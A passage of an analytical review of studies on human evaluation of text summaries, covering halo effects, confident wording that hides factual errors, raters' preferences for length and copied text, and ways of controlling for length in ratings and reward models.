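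One of the eight systems was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Experts and crowd raters both scored it highest for linguistic quality. The experts ranked it sixth for overall quality, significantly behind their top three, but the crowd raters ranked it first. The crowd raters had noticed some of its weakness, because they ranked it only fourth for content.

Across the eight systems, the crowd raters' overall scores correlate at 0.95 with their scores for linguistic quality and at 0.79 with their scores for content. The experts' overall and linguistic scores correlate at only 0.14, or at 0.50 when the baseline is excluded. Gillick and Liu suggest that readability matters more to amateurs, or is at least easier for them to identify.

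Gillick and Liu did not manipulate readability, and the groups differed in more than expertise. The crowd raters hadn't seen the articles, and many were careless. Gillick and Liu rejected nearly 30% of the crowd's work because the raters had finished in under 25 seconds. Two crowd raters scoring the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average, so the baseline's narrow first place means little, though noise is a poor explanation for the gap between first and sixth.

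The baseline took its sentences directly from one news article, so they were probably true but lacked information from the other nine. The result suggests that raters can value readability over coverage, but it can't show that readability hides errors.

### Accuracy scores and the overall impression

In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), five crowd raters and three experts, who had the source articles, scored summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles for coherence, accuracy, fluency and relevance, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. The crowd raters' scores also looked much the same on all four scales. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that an overall impression may have influenced each score.

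They print three summaries of an article about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover:

| Summary | Accuracy (experts / crowd) | Fluency (experts / crowd) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 / 3.8 | 5.0 / 3.4 |
| Fluent, with factual errors | 2.0 / 3.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 |
| Accurate, with repeated words | 5.0 / 3.2 | 1.7 / 2.8 |

The last summary contains the phrase "camera camera camera" but no false statements. The crowd raters still scored it slightly lower on accuracy than the fluent summary with errors. With five raters per summary, that 0.2 difference could easily be chance, and the researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem. The larger contrast is between the experts, who lowered the accuracy score by three points for the factual errors, and the crowd raters, who lowered it by less than half a point.

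This looks like a halo effect, though it may not start from fluency. The crowd raters gave the clumsy summary almost the same fluency score as the others, so they seem to have been responding to some vaguer impression. They weren't answering at random, since their agreement with one another (0.49, where 1 is perfect) was slightly higher than the experts' initial agreement (0.41).

The experts' agreement rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they reviewed their disagreements and could see one another's scores. Later papers have used the same ratings to argue for relying on experts. *HaRiM+* (2022) plotted the two groups' average ratings against each other and found no relationship, and *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) reports that experts agreed much better about the relevance of different systems' summaries. Because both papers reuse the same ratings,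 neither independently confirms that experts are more reliable, and some of the experts' agreement comes from the second round. But checking the article can settle a dispute about accuracy, and when Fabbri and colleagues inspected examples, they sided with the experts.

Even careful ratings can't separate fluency from accuracy if the systems that write badly also get facts wrong. Across the systems in SummEval, the experts' average scores for fluency and accuracy correlate at 0.97, and still at 0.84 without the two least accurate systems. The experts, too, may have let their impression of one quality affect their score for the other, or weak models may have had both faults.

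Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested for a halo effect more directly. They showed crowd raters some outputs that a language model had written for a different request, and told them to judge facts regardless of what the request said. These outputs were irrelevant but should have contained no more false statements than usual. Raters nevertheless reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression and then expect a response they dislike to contain errors.

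The researchers manipulated relevance, not fluency. Their test shows that a fault in relevance can lower the accuracy score, which makes it plausible that clumsy writing would too.

### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told five language models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid this instruction from the crowd raters. The tasks were summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. The raters marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out cases where the model refused to answer.

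| Tone | Misrepresents the request or source (crowd / researchers) | Factually wrong (crowd / researchers) | Repetitive (crowd / researchers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% / 14.6% | 7.1% / 12.5% | 2.3% / 4.2% |
| No instruction | 5.0% / 15.2% | 4.3% / 20.3% | 3.2% / 5.1% |
| Assertive | 2.6% / 19.3% | 2.2% / 24.6% | 1.2% / 10.5% |

The crowd raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. For misrepresentation, the error type closest to inaccuracy in a summary, the crowd reported errors at 58% of the researchers' rate in cautious outputs and 13% of their rate in assertive ones. These percentages aren't exactly detection rates, because the two groups may have flagged different outputs.

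Judging from their percentages, the researchers appear to have sampled only about 50 to 60 outputs per tone. For misrepresentation, the percentages are consistent with 7 errors in 48 cautious outputs and 11 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be chance. The assertive outputs may therefore have been no worse than the cautious ones, but nothing supports the crowd raters' answers, which would imply that they were better.

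The repetition figures help distinguish a halo effect from a reluctance to check. Raters can see repetition without opening the source or searching the web, yet the crowd raters reported it in 1.2% of assertive outputs and the researchers in 10.5%. The researchers' figure is uncertain because it is based on about six outputs. If it holds up, the effort of checking can't be the whole explanation, and the confident tone must have made the outputs seem better overall.

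Assertiveness is different from fluency, though, and almost all the outputs were already fluent. In the first experiment, raters found language errors in only about 1% of them, so Hosking and colleagues dropped that category. The instruction also changed more than the tone, since the cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

The same experiment included instructions to use simple or complex language. Raters missed most errors either way, but complex language didn't make them miss noticeably more, which suggests that not every kind of polish hides errors. The crowd's rate for misrepresentation was 25% of the researchers' when the language was simple (4.1% against 16.7%) and 24% when it was complex (2.4% against 10.2%). For factual errors, the crowd's rate was 20% of the researchers' with simple language and 24% with complex language.

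Factual errors also had little influence on the overall scores. When Hosking and colleagues used the errors marked by one group of raters to predict the overall scores given by another, refusing to answer lowered the predicted score the most, while misrepresentation and factual errors lowered it much less. Some raters may have missed the errors, and others may have noticed them but not minded much. When raters had to look for specific errors first, their overall scores followed those errors more closely, which is a reason to ask about accuracy explicitly.

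### Separate scales for coherence and accuracy

Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 rubric scores accuracy separately from coherence, and its coherence scale gives grammar less weight than meaning. On the 7-point accuracy scale, a summary with a substantial unsupported statement scores about 4, and one with even a trivial unsupported statement scores at most 5.

Suppose a summary of the post about a first date at the beach says that the couple will drive there, when they plan to cycle. It may earn a 7 for coherence, but it can get no more than 5 for accuracy. Under this limit, raters must decide whether the summary contains anything unsupported rather than rely only on a general impression, which should leave less room for a halo effect.

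The ceiling works only if the rater notices the error, and it applies only to the accuracy score. Raters could base the overall score on any qualities they thought important. The pairwise comparisons used to train the reward models had no ceiling, so a fluent summary with a small error could still win.

Separate scales alone are not enough. Fabbri and colleagues also gave each quality its own scale and definition, and told raters to penalise invented facts, but their crowd raters still scored the qualities alike. OpenAI trained its raters, which probably helped them apply the distinctions. A stricter design would have different people score coherence and accuracy, so that no rater's opinion of the writing could affect their accuracy score.

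OpenAI's models trained on human feedback are unlikely to have beaten its supervised models just by writing more smoothly, because all the models scored high on coherence and their overall scores rose with coverage.

Raters could still have missed errors in every system's summaries because the writing was fluent. If they missed half of all errors, a system with errors in 20% of its summaries would appear to have them in 10%, and one with errors in 10% would appear to have them in 5%. The ranking would be right, but both systems would look more accurate than they were, and the gap between them would be half its true size. If raters then prefer the less accurate system for its coverage, they will underestimate how much accuracy they are giving up.

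### Checking one clause at a time

Raters who give a whole summary a single accuracy score can easily miss one inaccurate sentence. *Averaging Bias* (2026) looked for such sentences in summaries that human raters had labelled accurate. It called a summary suspicious if each of five language models flagged at least one sentence in it. The share of suspicious summaries ranged from 2% to 40% across four benchmarks. A person then checked a sample of 78 flagged sentences against the sources and confirmed errors in 61.

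The benchmark with the 40% figure had 22 confirmed errors among 28 flagged sentences. If that rate holds for the rest of the flagged sentences, roughly three in ten of its supposedly accurate summaries contain an error. There may be more, since an error could go uncounted if even one of the five models missed it. But *Averaging Bias* didn't vary fluency, and some of the original raters may have noticed a small error and still judged the summary accurate enough.

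Such errors are hard to spot from the style of modern summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* lists examples from recent models' summaries of research papers. One summary ranks Claude closest to human references, followed by GPT, although GPT was closest in the paper's results. Another misnames a method as "FactCheck" instead of "FaStFact". Both sentences read as well as they would with the right names, so readers can catch the mistakes only by checking the source.

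Checking facts takes much more work when the source is long. A rater can confirm a true statement by finding one passage that supports it, but to reject an invented one, the rater has to be confident that nothing in the document supports it. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) studied summaries of about 200 words, written from science-fiction stories of about 5,200 words and biomedical articles of about 3,100. They compared ratings of whole summaries with scores based on the share of short units, often clauses, that raters marked as supported.

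Raters agreed more about the small units. On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation between raters' scores for the same story summary fell from 18.5 to 6.8. For summaries of biomedical articles, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3, and from 11.7 to 9.3 when the researchers restricted the models from copying long phrases.

Some of this improvement comes from averaging, because chance mistakes partly cancel across a rater's 20 judgments. The whole-summary scores for the stories also came from an earlier study with different raters. Raters could also agree closely and still be wrong, if they all missed the same error. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, so the main practical gains were greater precision and knowing where the errors were.

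Krishna and colleagues also planted errors, which gives a better idea of what raters can catch. They altered 50 clauses in human-written story summaries, for example by changing a name or adding a "not". They then adjusted the surrounding text so that the summary didn't contradict itself, and raters could find the errors only by checking the story. Raters judged these clauses and 50 unaltered ones, and were right 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

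Raters can evidently find errors in a well-written summary if they have to check each clause. But Krishna and colleagues did not plant the same errors in clumsy summaries, so the test doesn't measure the effect of fluency. It was also easier than ordinary rating in one respect, because half of the clauses were false, which gave raters good reason to stay alert.

This kind of checking is slow. Raters took a median of 41 seconds per clause, and almost two minutes for each of the first five, while they were still learning the story. At around ten words per clause, a 227-word summary has about 23 clauses and takes around 16 minutes to check. Someone earning 7 cents per summary is unlikely to spend that long.

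Shortcuts for checking summaries helped only a little. Software that highlighted the most relevant sentences in the story helped raters check the first few clauses faster but didn't improve accuracy (92%). Most of the five raters Krishna and colleagues questioned said highlights couldn't replace reading the whole source. Checking a random half of the clauses gave nearly the same ranking of summaries as checking them all, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89. Checking half works when errors are common, but if a summary has a single false clause, the rater will miss it half the time.

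### Copied text against fluent paraphrase

OpenAI's raters often preferred passages copied from the source to smooth paraphrases, which suggests that fluency alone didn't determine their choices. In 2019, they chose copied Reddit sentences over mostly inaccurate paraphrases, and in 2020, they chose the first three sentences of news articles (lead-3) over the reference summaries.

The news result is weaker evidence than it seems that raters put accuracy before fluency, because a journalist's opening sentences are usually well written too. The experts in SummEval scored lead-3 above the reference summaries for accuracy (4.98 against 4.47), but also for fluency (4.94 against 4.79) and especially for coherence (4.16 against 3.26).

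The Reddit result is harder to explain by fluency, since the copied sentences came from ordinary users' posts. Either the accuracy of the copies or the shortcut of looking for copied sentences could account for it. Raters in Krishna and colleagues' study found highlights most useful when a summary was nearly a verbatim copy, because the highlight then led straight to the matching passage. Since copied text is quicker to confirm, reluctance to spend time checking could lead raters both to overlook an error in a fluent summary judged alone and to reject an accurate paraphrase shown next to a copied summary.

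## Later studies of which features predict raters' choices

In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) found that length barely predicted which summaries people chose, although raters often complained that one system's summaries were too short. The researchers had GPT-3, BRIO and T0 each summarise 100 recent articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. Three raters read each article, chose the best and worst of its summaries, and explained their choices. The researchers deliberately did not define quality, and asked raters to choose the summary they would rather see if they came across them on social media with a link to the article.

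The table shows each system's average length and how often a majority of raters called it best or worst. Raters could name more than one summary, so the columns may not add up to 100%.

| | CNN: words | Best | Worst | BBC: words | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 68 | 58% | 9% | 28 | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 58 | 36% | 24% | 20 | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 40 | 8% | 67% | 20 | 30% | 29% |

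GPT-3's summaries got the most "best" votes on both sites and were also the longest. To check whether length explained the votes, Goyal and colleagues correlated the difference in length between GPT-3's summary and the runner-up's on each article with the difference in "best" votes. The correlation was 0.17 on CNN and 0.02 on BBC, and they conclude that length alone can't explain GPT-3's lead. Yet shortness was one of the most common reasons raters gave for putting T0 last on CNN.

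Both findings can hold because the runner-up on CNN was BRIO, so the correlation left T0 out. T0's summaries were on average 18 words shorter than BRIO's, while BRIO's and GPT-3's differed by only about nine words. Raters also complained that T0 missed key points and wasted space on long quotations. For an article about mortgage rates, T0 wrote 36 words that mention neither the latest fall in rates nor the Federal Reserve's efforts to control inflation. GPT-3 covered both in 51 words. A rater who calls T0's summary too short may mean that something is missing from it. On BBC, where T0 wrote as much as BRIO, raters no longer made this complaint.

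A weak correlation also doesn't rule out an effect of length. If GPT-3 had written exactly nine words more than BRIO on every article and won for that reason alone, there would have been no correlation, because the difference in length would never have varied. The difference did vary, so the test is informative, but it is incomplete. Assuming that raters voted independently, the CNN results imply that GPT-3 led BRIO by roughly 0.4 votes out of three per article, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. If the difference in length had a standard deviation of 15 words, then with the CNN correlation of 0.17, nine extra words would predict 0.17 × (9 / 15) × 1.7 = 0.17 extra votes, or around 40% of the lead. With only 100 articles, the true correlation could also be anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.35. On BBC, the correlation of 0.02 implies that length played almost no part in the result.

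Copying doesn't explain GPT-3's success either. On CNN, 41% of the word pairs in its summaries were new, compared with 36% for BRIO. On BBC, 42% were new, compared with 61% for BRIO and 67% for T0. Raters preferred GPT-3 on both datasets, though it copied less than the runner-up on CNN and more on BBC. They often rejected BRIO's BBC summaries as misleading or wrong, so copying may have helped GPT-3 there by keeping its summaries accurate.

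### Features in OpenAI's comparisons

Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, used the human judgments that OpenAI released with its 2020 study to try to rank many features at once. They sampled 5,000 Reddit comparisons and built 2,058 more Reddit pairs and 1,254 CNN/DM pairs from summaries that raters had scored separately, treating the summary with the higher overall score as the preferred one.

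The team sorted summaries into quarters by length, by how much of the source they reused and by their share of new words. GPT-4 judged, yes or no, whether each summary was fluent, whether it was clear, and whether it matched the source's style and purpose, such as asking for advice. It also split each summary into single facts and checked whether the source supported each fact and whether each fact concerned the source's main subject.

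The researchers then treated the features as players in a league. Features that both summaries shared dropped out, and each remaining feature of the winning summary counted as beating each remaining feature of the losing one. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking sports teams, gave every feature a strength *p* such that:

P(feature i beats feature j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

The fitting procedure repeatedly adjusts the strengths until they predict the results as well as possible, and scales them to add up to 1. The table lists the five strongest and five weakest features for the Reddit comparisons and for news.

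| Reddit, most favoured | Reddit, least favoured | News, most favoured | News, least favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same purpose as the post (0.074) | Three or more unsupported facts (0.007) | Longest quarter, in tokens (0.089) | Three or more off-topic facts (0.003) |
| Clear (0.059) | Three or more off-topic facts (0.010) | Longest quarter, in characters (0.088) | Shortest quarter, in characters (0.005) |
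| Same style as the post (0.050) | Two off-topic facts (0.013) | Same style as the article (0.087) | Shortest quarter, in tokens (0.006) |
| Fluent (0.043) | Reuses least of the source (0.013) | Reuses most of the source (0.075) | Two off-topic facts (0.006) |
| Reuses most of the source (0.040) | Shortest quarter, in characters (0.014) | Same purpose as the article (0.075) | Three or more unsupported facts (0.006) |

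On Reddit, being in the longest quarter of summaries ranks only eighth among the features that predict raters' choices, and Hu and colleagues conclude that longer isn't always better there. Being in the third quarter by length is almost as strong a predictor (0.032 against 0.034), so the benefit of length seems to level off. Purpose ranks first, which may help explain why OpenAI's smaller reward model gave higher scores to summaries with an added "What should I do?".

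Having no unsupported facts ranks only seventh on Reddit and tenth on news, and having a single unsupported fact is in neither the top ten nor the bottom ten. Raters did penalize summaries with several unsupported facts, so perhaps they overlooked isolated errors or thought them minor. GPT-4's mistakes in identifying unsupported facts could also have hidden part of the effect. It was right 89% of the time in the team's checks, whereas length in characters can be measured exactly.

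Ranks make it hard to compare length with accuracy, because one feature can rank high simply by having weak rivals. Dividing the strength of the best category by that of the worst gives a clearer picture:

| | Reddit comparisons | Reddit scores | News scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest quarter / shortest quarter (characters) | 2.4 | 3.6 | 16.5 |
| No unsupported facts / three or more | 5.6 | 2.9 | 4.7 |

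A ratio of 2.4 corresponds to a predicted 71% chance that the first feature beats the second, and a ratio of 16.5 to a 94% chance. Length clearly mattered on Reddit too, about as much as unsupported facts in one set of judgments and less in the other, but it mattered far more on news.

These numbers don't isolate the effect of length. In the paper's example about a computer science graduate who can't find a job, one summary has seven features and the other has eight after the shared features are removed, which makes 56 contests between features. The second summary is longer and contains an unsupported fact. If a rater chose it for its thoroughness, the unsupported fact would get as many wins as the length. Longer summaries also tend to reuse more of the source, so the method can't show whether raters liked the words or the content.

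Another weakness of the comparison between Reddit and news is that OpenAI's news summaries varied far more in length than its Reddit ones. The shortest quarter of the news summaries probably included many from models trained only on Reddit, and the longest quarter probably included many lead-3 summaries. Much of the apparent effect of length may therefore come from differences between the systems that wrote the summaries. The paper also contradicts its own results when it says off-topic content has little effect on news, since having three or more off-topic facts is the least favoured feature of all.

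### Close comparisons

Surface features might matter most when two summaries are about equally good. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) studied such cases in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using pairs from the same OpenAI data that more than one person had judged. They trained a reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the most agreement, those with the least, a spread of agreement levels, and a random sample.

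The model trained on a range of agreement levels predicted new choices best, and the one trained on the least agreement did worst. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores for news summaries with expert ratings from SummEval. For relevance, the rank correlation was 0.09 for the least-agreement model, 0.51 for the most-agreement model and 0.74 for the one trained on a range. The least-agreement model had evidently learned little about relevance, but that would happen even if its labels were mostly random. They did not test whether it had learned to favour length or copying instead.

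Their own warning about superficial features applies to the opposite case, where one summary is obviously worse. Raters all agree on such pairs, and a reward model may be able to predict the choice from a crude clue without learning what makes a summary good.

If raters share a strong bias, they should tend to agree even when two summaries are equally good. In one of the paper's examples, raters split 11 to 11 between a 23-word and a 33-word summary of a post about a road trip. They can't have had a strong shared preference for the longer one unless something else about the shorter one offset it. In another example, all 22 raters chose the summary that was two words shorter. Weak biases are harder to rule out. If 60% of raters favour the longer of two equally good summaries, two randomly chosen raters will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), close to the 50% expected by chance.

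Raters can also split evenly because they have opposite tastes. Goyal and colleagues found that all three raters chose GPT-3 on fewer than 30% of articles, and that at least one rater chose the runner-up as best on more than 60%. The raters' written reasons also varied considerably. Some of the disagreement is presumably due to inattention, but careful raters could also disagree because some want exact figures and others want a readable overview.

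### Writing one way and choosing another

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 with freelance writers gives a closer look at individual tastes, because the average lengths of their summaries were within about a word of each other. GPT-3 kept exceeding the word limit, so the researchers had to ask it for 25 words to get about 50.

GPT-3's summaries had a density of 12.1, compared with 2.1 for the writers', and a fragment coverage of 0.92, compared with 0.81. In a sample of ten pairs, the writers never copied a whole sentence, though they hadn't been told to avoid it. Raters as a group favoured neither, but some leaned towards GPT-3 and others towards the writers, and the researchers describe these individual preferences as stable.

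One of the six raters had also written summaries for the study. This person paraphrased heavily when writing (a density of 2.5), but 57% of the time preferred GPT-3's summaries, which copied more from the source. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so the preference could be chance. Still, the result gives no sign that people want to read the kind of summary they write. Supervised training and human feedback may therefore push a model towards different styles.

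The researchers had expected paraphrase to fit more facts into the same number of words. But when they asked raters which summary contained more facts, raters chose the more abstractive one only 51.1% of the time. Raters agreed moderately on this question (an alpha of 0.32), much more than on overall preference (0.07). They could evidently judge the amount of information with some consistency, but it didn't determine which summary they preferred.

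Individual raters can have real preferences for copying or paraphrase even when raters as a group choose the copied version 50% of the time. If half the raters choose it 60% of the time and the other half 40%, the preferences cancel out. A reward model trained on all their choices would learn no general preference for copying, but a model would learn one if its developers had hired mostly raters from the first group.

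### How long readers want summaries to be

There is little direct evidence about how long readers want summaries to be. In *Can Language Models Capture Human Writing Preferences for Domain-Specific Text Summarization?* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 200 university students summarised lecture notes on ten machine-learning topics, with no limit on length. Their 2,000 summaries form the LecSumm dataset. Most are between 200 and 800 words long, and 200 to 400 is the most common range.

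Luo and colleagues interpret this as a preference for concise summaries, but they measured what students wrote, not what they preferred to read. The students may have written less to save effort, since each received $100 for all ten summaries regardless of length. Someone revising for an exam might happily read 1,000 words that they wouldn't have written for that fee. Summary length does depend heavily on the source, since even a short LecSumm summary is several times as long as a typical news summary. Models fine-tuned on the students' summaries produced longer ones than the students did, with more than 75% exceeding 800 words.

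*NexusSum* (2025) comes closer to measuring readers' reactions, because people rated summaries of three Korean television dramas on a 5-point scale. A simple prompt that asked for 600 words produced only 219 on average, while the NexusSum system produced 609. Rewriting the NexusSum summaries in a more concise and fluent style raised their readability by 1.5 points. This suggests that readers found the longer originals hard to read, but the rewriting changed the style as well as the length, and three dramas are a small sample.

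When asked how to improve AI summaries of academic search results, several participants in *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) wanted even shorter summaries. Another wanted more detail about the papers, including the sample's demographics, the type of data and the main variables. Either change could suit someone deciding which papers to open, depending on how they decide. These are suggestions from interested users, so they don't show how common either preference is.

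### Why length mattered more in some studies

The table compares the studies that measured how length relates to preference. In the OpenAI rows, both summaries came from the same model. The RoSE figure is based on ratings by people who had read the article.

| Study | Source | Summary length | Instructions | Result for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | Reddit posts | Up to 48 tokens | Essence first, with some weight on concision | Longer won 54–57% |
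| OpenAI, 2020 | CNN/DM | About 300 characters | Essence first, with some weight on concision | Longer won 62% |
| RoSE, 2022 | CNN/DM | 56–78 words | All the key points and only those | Correlation 0.55 within an article |
| Goyal and colleagues | CNN | 68 and 58 words | The summary you would rather see | Correlation 0.17 |
| Goyal and colleagues | BBC | 28 and 20 words | The summary you would rather see | Correlation 0.02 |

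The results disagree less than they seem to. If the longer summary wins a share *s* of comparisons, the correlation between being longer and winning is 2*s* − 1. OpenAI's figures therefore convert to correlations of about 0.09 to 0.14 on Reddit and 0.25 on news. Goyal and colleagues' 0.17 for CNN falls between them, so what they reported as a weak correlation is about as large as what OpenAI reported as a modest advantage for length. The conversion is rough because it ignores how much longer one summary is than the other.

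RoSE's much higher figure probably reflects other differences between its 12 systems as well as length. Goyal and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by comparing the same two systems each time, and OpenAI did so by comparing summaries within one model. *DecipherPref* has the same problem as RoSE and also found a very large effect for news summaries.

How much the summaries vary in length also matters. A news summary that grows from 40 to 58 words may gain a fact that readers need, while another ten words may only make it smoother. Goyal and colleagues thought GPT-3's summaries contained about as much information as the others but were easier to read, despite being wordier. On BBC, every system was limited to a single sentence, which left little room for an extra point.

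The source text may also affect how much length matters to raters. A news article usually contains more facts worth reporting than a Reddit post about one problem, so a longer summary of it can include more useful information. OpenAI's data fit this explanation, but its news summaries also varied more in length, and no study has compared the two kinds of source using summaries that vary equally in length.

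Instructions could plausibly explain the rest. Raters who must look for all the key points have a reason to reward length, whereas someone choosing what to see on social media may be satisfied with the main point. The studies differ in so many other ways that this remains a guess. But all of them asked raters to read the source, or at least gave it to them, so a longer summary added only a few seconds to their reading. Those seconds are a larger share of the reading time for people who read a summary instead of the article, who may therefore care more about brevity than any of these raters did.

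## Ways of controlling for length and copying, and what each can show

Researchers can control for length by changing the question they ask raters, the summaries they show them, or the way they calculate the result. These methods hold different things fixed, so they support different conclusions.

### A length budget for each summary

OpenAI's book study, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, changed the question to which summary made better use of its own length, because the team did not want its models to write up to the length limit, as the 2020 policies had.

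The system split a book into about 200 passages and summarised each one. It then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, summarised each group, and repeated the process until a summary covered the whole book. Summaries were limited to 128 tokens for a passage, 192 at the next level and 384 above that, and the team cut off anything longer before raters saw it. The coverage rule also discouraged padding, because raters were told to penalise unnecessary small details as well as important omissions.

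The team found that length had an insignificant effect, so it did not control for length afterwards, but it reports no correlation or margin of error. Even a precisely measured effect of zero would be ambiguous, because raters may have stopped favouring length, or they may still have liked longer summaries but marked some of them down because the question reminded them to. In the second case, the two tendencies could cancel out on average even if some padded summaries still won and some fuller ones unfairly lost.

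A more direct test would be to add a sentence of filler to a summary and ask raters to compare the two versions, taking each one's length budget into account. The padded version should lose because it uses a larger budget to convey the same content. If raters chose it half the time, they would still be favoring length to some extent. OpenAI does not report such a test.

The lengths of the trained models' summaries are better evidence, since training can turn a slight preference into a large change in behaviour. Partway through the project, the team raised the maximum length from 192 tokens to 384, but typical lengths stayed much closer to 192. Most training runs used a penalty weight β of 0.02, compared with 0.05 in 2020. With β at 0.02, the 55% preference for length in the earlier example would lead an ideal policy to write the longer of two equally probable summaries about 22,000 times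 as often as the shorter one, compared with 55 times as often at 0.05. A real policy falls well short of that, but if it were trained on such a reward, its summaries should still have lengthened towards 384 tokens.

However, training may have stopped too early for the drift to appear. The starting model had also learned from human-written summaries with suggested lengths of roughly 100 to 200 tokens, which would have kept the policy's summaries near that length. The evidence favours a real reduction in length bias, but it is indirect.

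It is also unclear how much of the result is due to the budget question. RoSE's raters were given a similar instruction, to look for all the important points and only those, yet their scores rose strongly with length. OpenAI's book raters were trained and paid by the hour, and many had worked on the 2020 study. To isolate the question's effect, OpenAI would have needed a second group of raters to judge the same summaries without it.

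Asking how well a summary uses its length budget also measures something narrower than usefulness. A 60-word summary might contain the five most important facts in an article, and a 120-word summary nine of the ten most important. The short one used its budget perfectly and the long one didn't, but a reader with a minute to spare would learn more from the long one. Older evaluation campaigns avoided this conflict by giving every system the same maximum length, a practice that Liu and colleagues cite in the RoSE paper.

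### Comparing summaries of similar length

Researchers can instead keep the question unchanged and compare only summaries of about the same length. Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon (2020) did this in *Fill in the BLANC* while testing BLANC, an automatic score for how much a summary helps a language model guess hidden words in the source text. They adjusted two summarization systems to match a third in average length, then had ten trained raters score summaries from all three.

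Giving the systems equal average lengths kept any one of them from gaining an advantage, but individual summaries still varied in length. Raters' scores for 555 summaries of CNN/DM articles correlated with length at 0.41. The raters saw one summary at a time, so side-by-side comparison can't explain the correlation.

For a stricter check, Vasilyev and colleagues kept only the summaries of 200 to 350 characters from a pool of 855, which included some written by people. BLANC's correlation with raters' scores fell from 0.22 to 0.15, and the correlation for a rival measure, which compares word frequencies in the summary and the source, fell from 0.28 to 0.13.

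Part of the original agreement between these measures and the raters may therefore have come from length. BLANC scores did tend to rise with length, with a correlation of 0.47 on the 555 CNN/DM summaries. But summaries of similar length probably also vary less in quality, which would lower the correlations too. Only 319 summaries fell within the length band, which gives each correlation a standard error of about 0.06, so chance could easily explain the drop in BLANC's correlation but is less likely to explain the rival measure's.

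Restricting summaries to a narrower range of lengths excludes more articles. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept only articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words, and told the summarising models to write about 100. Nine fairly small language models then judged the human summaries against the machine ones. They rarely chose the human summary, and they preferred the machine's more strongly when the two shared less wording.

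Instructing the summarising models on length makes it less likely that the judges were just choosing longer text. But this control depends on the models obeying the instruction, and GPT-3 repeatedly exceeded its word limit in the comparison with freelance writers.

The band reduced the sample from 2,000 articles per dataset to 286 from CNN/DM and 276 from WikiSum, a collection of how-to articles. The remaining human summaries from CNN/DM were nearly twice as long as that dataset's average of about 55 words. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are limited to this subset.

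*reWordBench* (2025) required even closer matches when it compared answers obtained with two reward models, using only pairs that differed by no more than three tokens. This left 100 to 250 pairs in each of three tests. A language model judge preferred the new reward model's answers in 58%, 57% and 52% of them. The standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 pairs and about 3 with 250, so with 100 pairs even 58% would be less than two standard errors above an even split.

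Researchers can keep all the source texts by having every system write to a common length. *ThreadSumm* (2026) reports automatic scores for five summarisers of online discussions, at their usual lengths and at a controlled length of 70 to 78 words. The table compares the paper's own system with mRedditSumm, the next best on all three measures at the usual lengths. QAGS and SummaC estimate accuracy, and ROUGE-1 is ROUGE on single words.

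| | Words | QAGS | SummaC | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreadSumm, usual length | 169 | 52.7 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| mRedditSumm, usual length | 117 | 44.9 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| ThreadSumm, controlled | 73 | 45.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| mRedditSumm, controlled | 78 | 39.4 | 29.6 | 26.4 |

ThreadSumm's lead narrowed on two measures and reversed on SummaC. ThreadSumm's summaries had to shrink by 57% and mRedditSumm's by only a third, so some of the change may reflect how well each system works under a short limit. The controlled scores are useful to anyone who needs 75-word summaries, but less relevant to someone who would use ThreadSumm at its usual length.

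### A penalty in the score

RoSE's correction leaves both the summaries and the raters' task unchanged. Liu and colleagues multiplied each summary's content score, the share of the reference summary's facts it contains, by a penalty for length:

normalised score = content score × exp( min( 0, (1 − |s|/|r|) / α ) )

Here |s| is the number of words in the summary, |r| is the number in the reference summary, and α is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. If the summary is no longer than the reference, the exponent is zero and the content score stays the same. If it is longer, the exponent is negative and the score falls, with a smaller α making it fall faster.

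For example, if α is 1.5 and a 75-word summary contains 60% of the facts in a 50-word reference, the exponent is (1 − 1.5) / 1.5 = −0.33, so the score is multiplied by 0.72 and falls to 43%. With these numbers, the 75-word summary must contain about 40% more facts than a 50-word summary to earn the same score.

The next table shows four of the 12 systems on CNN/DM, with their ranks among all 12.

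| System | Average words | Content score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSum | 77.6 | 44.47 (2nd) | 34.87 (4th) |
| CTRLSum | 70.6 | 44.58 (1st) | 36.13 (2nd) |
| BRIO | 69.6 | 44.03 (3rd) | 37.20 (1st) |
| GLOBAL | 55.5 | 36.40 (12th) | 34.07 (5th) |

GSum and CTRLSum were almost level before the length penalty. Afterwards CTRLSum led by 1.26 points, because GSum used seven more words to include the same share of facts. That seems a fair reason to prefer CTRLSum. GLOBAL's rise from last to fifth is more debatable, since it included clearly fewer of the reference facts than most of the other systems and gained places because their summaries were longer.

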